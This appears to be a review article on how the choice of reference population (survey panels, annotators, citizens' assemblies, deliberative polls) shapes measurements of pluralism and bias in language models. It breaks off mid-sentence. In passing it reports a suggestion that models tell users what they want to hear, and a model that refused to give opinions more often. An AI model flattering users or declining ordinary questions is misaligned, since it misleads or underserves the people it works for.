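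Quotas are still useful. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compares 13,053 respondents from nine sources and finds that samples with quotas were more representative in attitudes as well as demographics. The quota samples often had more careless respondents, but two attention checks early in the survey helped without making the sample less representative.

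Pollsters object to the label "representative" more than to the method. Langer (2026), who runs a polling firm, quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that researchers should avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer online panels. It would be more accurate to describe such a sample as "matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity", so that readers know what the researcher controlled and what they left to chance.

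### Rating an answer versus stating an opinion

A bus driver answering a survey about car-free streets gives her own opinion, whereas in a rating task she judges text someone else wrote. Suppose she opposes closing every street to cars. One response argues clearly for doing so, while another makes a muddled case for closing them with exemptions. If she has to choose the better response, she may pick the first because it is easier to follow. The dataset will then record her as preferring a position she rejects.

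*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gave people four responses to each of 60 prompts, with the responses written to differ on a dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. The paper acknowledges that participants may have judged the responses on other grounds, and might have used different criteria for prompts they had written themselves.

The wording of the rating question also matters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked people to compare two models on several qualities. Only 10 percent of comparisons ended in a tie when people judged which model was better overall, but 65 percent did when they judged trust, ethics and safety. Most people picked a winner without seeing any difference in ethics, so an overall preference is weak evidence about a rater's values.

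In OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by asking a narrower question: "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" The bus driver could give the clear response a low score because it omits her exemption, even if she admired the writing. She might still misjudge how well it represents her, but the question is at least about her opinion.

The best reason to use annotators is that they can judge open-ended text directly. OpinionQA's multiple-choice format rules out such text, and PLURALEVAL relies on a second model to interpret it. An annotator can read a model's answer as a user would and say whether it includes their own view.

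### How OvertonBench identifies viewpoints

Poole-Dayan and colleagues drew their 60 questions from two sources. Fifteen questions on subjects such as gun control, tariffs and the death penalty came from Model Slant, a 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall of how much political slant people see in chatbots' answers. The other 45 came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between models and people from many countries. Those 45 questions concern personal values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. The 1,208 participants gave 28,992 ratings.

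To group participants by their votes on one another's statements, the team adapted an algorithm from Polis, a tool for large online discussions. It works roughly as follows:

1. It records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for neutral, and leaves the statements a person never saw blank.
2. It groups people with similar votes, comparing them only on statements with votes from both sides of the comparison. To make up for missing votes, it multiplies a person's distances by √(d ÷ dᵢ), where *d* is the number of statements and *dᵢ* the number that person voted on.
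3. It starts a new group when someone is too far from all the existing ones, and merges groups that are nearly the same.

The team ran the algorithm with many settings and kept the result that separated the groups best. People approved 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups. This difference is a useful check that the groups are coherent, but the check is partly circular because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes.

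Some of the groups are tiny. On gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints. Three of the models represented two of them, for a coverage score of 2/13, or 0.15, yet the groups holding those two viewpoints contained 82 percent of participants. The published shares are consistent with a total of 61 people, with 50 in those two groups and one in each of the other 11. One participant with an unusual pattern of votes therefore counted as much as a group of dozens. Some of these people may hold rare but real views, while others may have voted carelessly.

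The rule that a group's ratings must average at least 4 out of 5 is stricter than the paper's formal definition of coverage, which requires only that a majority of the group feel represented. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.4, so the viewpoint doesn't count as covered. A group can hardly meet the rule without also meeting the definition. If a share *q* of the group gives a 4 or 5, the average is at most 3 + 2*q*, so it reaches 4 only if *q* is at least one half.

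### What the models scored

All eight models are now several generations old. The table shows their scores after a small statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions:

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted by group size | 15 political questions | 45 values questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
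| Llama 3.3 | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

On average, a response represented about 39 percent of the viewpoints. In the unweighted results for all 60 questions, only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average model, so the order of the others means little. The eight models together covered 69 percent of the viewpoints, so almost a third were missing from every response.

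The weighted scores average 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, so models often failed to represent even the most common view. On gun control, o4-mini received the weighted score of 0.66 described earlier, and the other seven models scored zero. Many people who wanted stricter laws may have felt partly represented by those seven, but not enough to bring the average up to 4.

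The ranking changed between the two sets of questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and seventh on the values questions, while DeepSeek V3 went from last to first. In the weighted results, o4-mini went from first to last. The same sample of Americans rated both sets, so a difference in population can't explain the reversal. A developer who chose a model using only the political questions would have picked one of the lowest-ranked models for questions about family and work.

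With only 15 political questions, one or two can have a large effect. o4-mini's weighted score on them was 0.540, against 0.397 for Llama 3.3 in second place, and about two thirds of that lead came from gun control and climate policy. The ranking also depends on the cut-off. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cut-offs between 3.6 and 3.9 and found the same top three models, but about five of the 28 possible pairs of models typically changed order.

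### Is a balanced answer a pluralistic one?

Model Slant measures something that seems close to pluralism. Its participants compared two responses to the same question and judged their political slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these results with their own for the 15 shared questions and found a correlation of −0.41, meaning that models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral.

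This correlation is based on only seven models. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate relationship in the opposite direction.

Neutrality and pluralism are still worth distinguishing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that a vague centrist answer may strike people as neutral while representing hardly anyone. When one group is very large, an answer can also represent most people without seeming neutral. On climate policy, o4-mini represented only the view of the roughly 80 percent of participants who supported regulation. Its weighted score was 0.80, although people on the other side could reasonably call the answer slanted.

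The comparison can't show whether different people would judge the models differently, because the two studies used different questions. One question was whether a response leaned towards a party, and the other was whether it represented the participant. Testing the effect of the population would require asking two groups of people the same question about the same responses.

### Do ratings change with the raters?

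In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and showed each participant five responses to gender-related prompts. Participants rated each response on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

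Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants' ratings for emotional awareness were 44 percent higher than white participants', and conservatives' were about 27 percent higher than liberals'. These figures come from a type of regression that normally estimates the odds of a higher rating. If the figures are differences in odds, the gaps are smaller than they sound. For example, if half of women's toxicity ratings were above a certain point on the scale, 18 percent lower odds would put 45 percent of men's ratings above it.

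People in the same group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A single score for "women" or "conservatives" therefore omits much of the variation that a pluralism evaluation should measure.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on feedback from liberal, white and female participants improved 3 to 5 percentage points more than those trained on feedback from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than keeping only the majority's. All the rated responses came from one unfiltered model, so the study shows that the choice of raters changes the ratings and the training, but not whether it changes which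 of several models scores highest.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the labels in existing datasets and the outputs of models match some groups' judgements more than others'. It collected 16,299 judgements from 1,096 people in 87 countries about whether actions were socially acceptable and whether statements were hateful. Both the labels and the outputs matched the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people most closely, and those of non-binary people and non-native English speakers least. The participants were unpaid volunteers on a website for online experiments. They came from more countries than most paid pools do, but the sample still depended on who chose to take part.

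PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the comparison to chatbots. The team used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated 21 models in 8,011 conversations. The models' ranking changed when the researchers recalculated it for different groups of participants. However, participants chose their own topics, so the groups were also judging different conversations.

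The most detailed ranking by demographic group is HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Petrova and colleagues at Prolific. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom, with separate targets for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The published analysis compares 28 models from 2025 and earlier.

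To separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, the team used a statistical model of each choice between two systems, A and B:

P(A wins) = e^η ÷ Z, P(tie) = ν ÷ Z, P(B wins) = e^−η ÷ Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

Here η is A's advantage with a particular rater. It combines A's overall lead with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, while ν controls how common ties are. Suppose A has an overall lead of 0.2 and ν is 0.22, so that equally good systems tie in a tenth of comparisons. Before any adjustments, A wins 54 percent of the time and B wins 36 percent. If the adjustments for older raters come to −0.4, η becomes −0.2, and B wins 54 percent of the time and A wins 36 percent.

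Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth.

Some of this movement is probably noise. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only about 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models had nearly the same scores. Chance alone could move a model by a place or two, but it is a less convincing explanation for age having nearly twice the effect of politics. The age effect matters for any pool with few older people, because a leaderboard based mostly on younger raters could put a different model first than older users would.

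HUMAINE measures which model people prefer, not whose opinions the model represents. About 72 percent of the conversations were requests for information, and the most common subject was health. Older people may prefer a different model than younger people do because of its tone or the length of its answers, even if the two groups don't disagree about values. To test pluralism, an evaluator would need to keep the demographic groups but replace the open conversations with contested questions.

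### Do paid respondents use AI to answer?

Paid raters have a reason to work quickly, and a chatbot can write an opinion for them in seconds. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because studies measure different things. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34 percent of participants on a crowdsourcing platform said they had used a language model for open-ended survey questions. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6 percent of a German sample on Prolific said they used AI to generate or choose answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That figure is better read as an upper limit, since people also copy text for other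 reasons.

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants with the tasks those people had completed on Prolific. About 68 percent had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, but only 1 percent of submissions involved its use. The most frequent users, 5 percent of participants, accounted for 64 percent of the cases. In more than half of the affected submissions, participants used ChatGPT to help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference.

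The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these people also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not collect. It could be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. Neither possibility makes 1 percent seem far off for Prolific as a whole, though a particular task could attract much more AI use.

AI use differs so much between platforms that the choice of platform matters more than the exact figure for Prolific. Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. From copying, pasting and other behaviour, they estimated that fewer than 10 percent used AI on Prolific, compared with more than 80 percent on MTurk. When they asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. Programs that complete whole surveys without a person are rarer. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample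 Providers* reports them in 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 percent on the other platforms tested. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded that research and built the detection tool, so it had an interest in the result.

Current safeguards against AI-assisted answers have gaps. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were submitted under instructions known to forbid AI. Prolific's check for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions, but half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed formats. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a newer check that covers every type of question, but this check looks for automated programs and might not catch a person who consults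 a chatbot in another window.

A rate of 1 percent would barely affect a measure of prevalence. By the same calculation as for AI comments on a forum, a true distance of 0.20 would appear as 0.198. At MTurk's rate of 80 percent, it would appear as 0.04, so a badly biased model would look almost unbiased.

Coverage is more fragile. With 60 participants per question and a 1 percent chance that each used AI, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one did. In OvertonBench, a single participant can form a viewpoint group, so one answer written with AI could add a view that no human in the sample holds. Evaluators could guard against this by also reporting scores that exclude groups with only one participant, although this would also remove some genuine rare opinions.

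Some evaluators replace raters with AI on purpose, because human studies are slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate a model on the political questions, using their written opinions and their ratings of other models. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But they replaced the ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven kept their human scores. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. It rises to 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first in the predictions but seventh in the human ratings. The predictions might help a developer discard weak versions of a model, but they can't replace the participants as the standard.

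## Can a citizens' assembly stand for the public?

Members of a citizens' assembly spend hours or days on a subject, hearing evidence and questioning experts before they reach conclusions, whereas survey panels, forums and annotator pools mostly record opinions that people already hold or form on the spot. *Maximally Random Sortition*, a 2026 paper on choosing assembly members, notes that Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to constitutional change, and that Brussels and Paris now have permanent assemblies. An evaluator who uses an assembly as the reference population gets considered opinions, but from a small group of volunteers who now know more about the subject than most of the public.

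### How does the lottery work?

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers choose an assembly in two stages. They first invite thousands of people at random, and typically 2 to 5 percent respond. An algorithm then draws the assembly from these volunteers. The ten real assemblies studied in the paper had between 20 and 170 members, and half had fewer than 38.

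A simple random draw from the pool would over-represent people who tend to volunteer, such as college graduates. Organisers therefore set quotas, upper and lower limits on the number of members with each trait. An assembly of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. The quotas usually cover gender, age, education and other traits relevant to the subject.

Quotas make the assembly look more like the public, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 40 places, and 180 of them are graduates. If 35 percent of the public have a degree, the quota reserves 14 places for graduates. Each graduate then has a 14 in 180 chance of selection, or about 8 percent, while everyone else has a 26 in 120 chance, or about 22 percent. No selection algorithm can equalise these chances and still meet the quota.

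### What did the new algorithm fix?

LEGACY, an algorithm that the British nonprofit Sortition Foundation used for years, made volunteers' chances of selection much more unequal than the quotas required. It picked members one at a time, each from people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. This usually produced an assembly that met the quotas, but the algorithm didn't control each volunteer's overall chance of being picked.

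Volunteers whose combination of traits was most overrepresented in the pool consistently had some of the lowest chances of being selected. Flanigan and colleagues scored each volunteer by dividing each trait's share of the pool by its share of the quotas, then multiplying the results for all of the person's traits. In the example above, the figure for graduates is 60 ÷ 35, or 1.7. If people over 65 made up 30 percent of the pool but 20 percent of the quotas, their figure would be 1.5, and a graduate over 65 would score about 2.6.

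The replacement, LEXIMIN, computes a lottery over whole assemblies that satisfy the quotas. It maximizes the lowest individual chance of selection, then the second lowest, and so on. There are far too many possible assemblies to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then searches for another assembly that would make the lottery fairer, and stops when there is none. Finally, the lottery is used to draw one assembly at random.

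| Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance with LEGACY | Lowest chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In the typical case, LEGACY gave 46 percent of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone. Flanigan and colleagues show that the least favoured volunteers can't have been overrepresented enough in the pool to have a normal overall chance of going from the population to the assembly. These volunteers typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance of selection, so they would have had to volunteer 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average response rate is 2 to 5 percent.

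*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that quotas on single traits do not protect combinations of them, so an assembly could have enough women and enough young people but too few young women. Researchers are also still debating what the lottery should aim for. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the choice of assembly as random as the quotas allow.

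A more serious problem for an evaluator is that LEXIMIN is fair only to people who volunteer. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the algorithm, expresses doubt that quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool. The formula for quota samples on Prolific applies here too. If 3 percent of people accept an invitation, and volunteers are 10 points more supportive of a policy than people with the same traits who refuse, the assembly will overstate public support for the policy by 9.7 points on average.

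Pew's cumulative response rate is also about 3 percent, so low participation doesn't by itself make an assembly worse than a good survey panel. But Pew corrects for party, past votes, volunteering and several other traits, while the ten assemblies set quotas for between four and eight categories. Giving up several days is also a bigger commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so people who agree to it may be more unusual. Organisers could reduce the error by asking volunteers their initial opinion on the subject and setting a quota for that too.

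### How precise is a group of 100?

Even if everyone accepted their invitation, a small assembly would be an imprecise measure of public opinion. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* agree with a statement, the 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

On an evenly split question, the 95% margin of error is 15.5 percentage points for an assembly of 40, 9.8 points for 100 people and 3.1 points for 1,000. Quotas can reduce the margin a little if the traits they cover are related to opinions.

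Discussion can increase the margin of error again, because people who talk to one another may end up with similar opinions. If members deliberate in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the opinions of two people in the same group, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of eight and a modest correlation of 0.1, the margin for 100 people rises from 9.8 to 12.8 percentage points.

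A random group of 100 also has a 37 percent chance of missing a view that 1 percent of the public hold. For an Overton test, an assembly is therefore a poor way to discover which views exist. But its members could be good judges of which views on an existing list are reasonable, since they would have heard the evidence for each.

### What changes when people deliberate?

The best data on this come from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small moderated groups. The groups question experts who disagree with one another, and then everyone answers the survey again. Unlike members of most citizens' assemblies, participants are not asked to agree on anything.

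An ordinary poll estimates what the public thinks now, while a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same information and time to discuss it. The results can differ without either being wrong. Whether the deliberative result deserves more weight is a question of values, but an evaluator has to say which one a model is supposed to match.

Deliberation can bring opposing groups closer together. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reanalysed four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, covering 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and AI chatbots. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the overall spread of opinions also fell slightly.

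One of the four was the American part of a Community Forum on chatbots that Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report results from 1,545 participants in four countries, who deliberated online over a weekend:

| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used ChatGPT or similar: before | After |
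|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Participants became more positive about AI in every country, but the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, so some of the change may reflect that experience rather than the arguments they heard.

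To separate the effect of deliberation from other events, the organisers also surveyed 1,108 people twice without inviting them to the forum. Subtracting any change in this control group from the change among participants gives an estimate of the effect:

Effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

The control group is a useful check, but it was not fully comparable to the group that deliberated. Only 39 percent of the people invited to deliberate took part, whereas 74 percent of the control group completed the second survey. The participants may have been more interested in AI and more willing to change their minds about it.

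The forum also recruited volunteers rather than drawing lots among the whole population. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. Chang and colleagues say their weighted results generalise to the population of each country, but that claim is too strong because participants had volunteered twice, first for the panel and then for the forum.

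Meta's third forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes another in November 2025, which involved five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, and 503 people in India and the United States.

### Do organisers and groups steer the result?

Whoever writes the briefing materials decides which facts and options participants consider. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to select this information and that no selection is completely neutral. At Meta's 2023 forum, participants discussed 38 prepared proposals, each with arguments for and against. If the materials left out a good argument, participants could still have raised it, but it would have started at a disadvantage.

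Organisers can limit this influence. An advisory committee vetted the materials for Meta's forum, and the small groups wrote their own questions for the experts. At a Danish assembly on breast cancer screening, a doctor, an anthropologist from a patient organisation and a health economist answered participants' questions but gave no general presentations, according to *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening*. This gave participants more control over the agenda, although the organisers still chose the three experts. A stronger test would give randomly chosen halves of an assembly different briefings and compare their conclusions.

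Participants may also change their answers because of group pressure. Confident people can dominate a discussion, and others may go along with the majority to avoid conflict. The software at Meta's forum controlled who spoke next and prompted quiet participants to talk. Deliberative polls collect opinions by questionnaire rather than by a show of hands, which makes it easier to disagree.

How opinions change during deliberation is some evidence against simple conformity. If everyone just moved part of the way towards the group's average, opinions would converge, but people would stay in the same order from most opposed to most supportive. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) argues that such averaging models often fail to explain how opinions mix in deliberation. It also cites earlier research in which statements backed by reasons changed opinions more. This doesn't rule out group pressure, since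 people can also change places in that order for social reasons.

### Which consultations are really assemblies?

AI companies have run several public consultations that people often group with citizens' assemblies. They differ in whether participants heard evidence, whether they discussed anything, and how they were selected.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 people voted on statements through Polis and added their own. The sample was meant to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race. Participants didn't question experts or talk to one another, so the project was closer to a survey with questions written by its respondents than to a citizens' assembly.

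Participants had to say that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this screening, the team received many confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample too much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But about 42 percent had not, and many who had may not have discussed it, so the views of people who knew little about AI are largely missing.

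Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the organisers' moderation reduced these to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, along with some that they considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. They then ranked the rest by a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis had divided participants into two groups by their voting patterns, so the score for a statement was:

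Consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The team chose a cut-off of about 0.72 so that the public's principles would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. A statement that everyone in group A and 70 percent of group B agreed with would score 0.70 and miss the cut-off. Because group A was nearly twice as large as group B, about 89 percent of all participants would have agreed with that statement.

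This rule protects the smaller group from having principles imposed on it, but it removes the disagreements that a pluralism evaluation needs. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the discarded statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

About half of the ideas in the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each set of principles and found that the model trained on the public's showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested.

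However, the publicly trained model matched Americans' survey answers less well. Its OpinionQA scores were 2 to 3 points lower for every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this was because the model refused to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. People can hold strong political opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics. An evaluator therefore needs to distinguish what a population believes from how it wants a model to behave.

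The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind that writes statements for a group to agree on, comes closer to a real assembly. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tests it in an online assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation selected to represent the United Kingdom on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions in 2023.

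Participants worked in small groups, and each person privately wrote an opinion. The system then drafted several group statements and predicted how each member would rank them. Participants ranked the drafts, criticised the winner, and ranked revised versions. They heard no expert testimony, so the experiment covered only the deliberation stage of an assembly.

Opinions still changed noticeably on some of the nine questions:

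| Statement | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinions on Brexit did not change, but the asylum result shows how much the timing of the survey can matter. If a model supported easier entry 45 percent of the time, its support would be 6 points too high compared with the first survey and 6 points too low compared with the second.

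The AI may also have influenced the opinions it was supposed to summarise. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards a position more often when the system's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it was more objective than it was. Evaluators should be cautious about using these opinions to test a language model, since another language model may have helped to shape them.

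OpenAI's 2025 consultation involved no deliberation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts and explained their choices, according to *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025). Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI chose the prompts in advance and generated the responses with AI.

The company then had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure depends on how the ranking model interpreted the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected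 its interpretation. The company adopted some changes that participants' answers supported, but left disagreements among participants for future research.

| Exercise | How people were chosen | Evidence or experts | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical citizens' assembly | Random invitations, quotas and a lottery | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's 2023 forum | Volunteers from opt-in panels | Yes | Yes, by video |
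| Collective Constitutional AI | Survey company, with screening | No | Only votes on statements |
| Habermas Machine assembly | Stratified random selection | No | In writing, through an AI mediator |
| OpenAI's 2025 consultation | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | No | No |

### Has anyone scored models against deliberated opinion?

DeliberationBench appears to be the only evaluation so far that uses deliberated human opinion as its standard. In it, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether talking to a model changes people's opinions in the same direction as taking part in a deliberative poll. They did not test the opinions that models express.

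The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of six models from 2025 and one of 12 topics. Three quarters discussed that topic with the model, while a control group chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the same proposals before and after the conversation. They compared the average change in rating for each of the 65 proposals with the change in the original deliberative poll.

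The changes were positively related for both the political and the chatbot questions. The control group showed no such relationship, which is good evidence that the content of the conversations mattered. But a positive relationship only means that opinions tended to move in similar directions. People may still have ended up with different opinions from the poll participants.

The conversations also did not bring people's opinions closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same, whereas it had shrunk in the deliberative polls. The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on the ten-point scale, although the difference from the control group was not quite statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

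DeliberationBench also found no significant overall differences between the six models, so it could not have helped a developer choose the best one. The poll results it uses as a standard will become outdated. The team left out immigration and other subjects because too much had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) instead has AI agents deliberate. According to its appendix, each agent rates a list of considerations and ranks policy options, then reads a transcript of the discussion and answers again. This measures how deliberation changes the agents' answers. To find out whether those answers resemble considered human opinion, an evaluator would also need people's answers to the same questions after deliberation.

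A direct test of a model's own opinions would be fairly simple, because deliberative polls already contain the necessary human data. An evaluator could put the 65 proposals to a model and calculate its distance from participants' answers before and after deliberation:

Difference = distance from opinions before − distance from opinions after

A positive result would mean the model was closer to considered opinion than to initial opinion. The evaluator would have to compare full distributions of answers instead of averages. Some new questions and a fresh poll would also be worthwhile, in case the model had seen the published results in training.

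### Why do individual votes matter?

Most citizens' assemblies end with agreed recommendations, which make a poor standard for pluralism. Suppose 100 members discuss car-free streets. Fifty want to expand them broadly, 30 want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 want to keep current access. The first 50 accept the exemptions as a compromise, so the assembly recommends expansion with exemptions by 80 votes to 20.

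If an evaluator treats this recommendation as the assembly's opinion, the standard becomes 100 percent support for expansion with exemptions. A model that matched the members' preferences exactly would have a total variation distance of 0.70 from that standard. Coverage would be just as misleading, because a response that mentioned only the compromise would score 1.0 against the recommendation but 0.33 against the three positions that members held.

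Even a record of the final vote would not fix this, because it shows who could accept the compromise, not who preferred it. The Habermas Machine experiments suggest how large the difference can be. In about a third of the discussions in one large group of participants, people said their original opinion still expressed their view better than the final group statement.

Deliberation can also actually narrow the range of opinions. In the same set of experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent. An evaluator who has only the agreed statement can't tell whether members came to agree or the statement left out their disagreement. The evaluator can distinguish the two by comparing each member's private answers from before and after deliberation.

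Some of these data already exist. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes from Collective Constitutional AI, and OpenAI released its participants' responses. Collective Constitutional AI's final list of principles left out the split on individual liberty and the common good, for example, but an evaluator could go back to the votes and use it.

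## How much does the choice of reference change findings of model bias?

A measurement of bias depends on the model, the people it is compared with, the questions, and the formula for distance. Survey panels, forums, annotator pools and citizens' assemblies include different people, but they usually also differ in their questions and how they count responses. If a model looks moderate against a survey and biased against a forum, any of these differences could explain the result. To isolate the effect of the people, a researcher has to keep the model, the questions and the formula the same.

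Few studies test a model against more than one reference population, and most of those compare groups within a single survey, as OpinionQA does with its 60 groups of Americans. Hardly any compare a survey with a forum, because poll respondents and forum users rarely judge the same questions. Yudkin and colleagues had online workers judge some of the same posts as AITA's users, but they did not test a model against both groups.

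### The same questions in 30 countries

The best recent test of changing only the people comes from Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers values and opinions. They then compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, who took the survey in 2023 and 2024. The models answered each question 20 times, always in English, and the researchers used the most common answer. For one person and one question, the score is:

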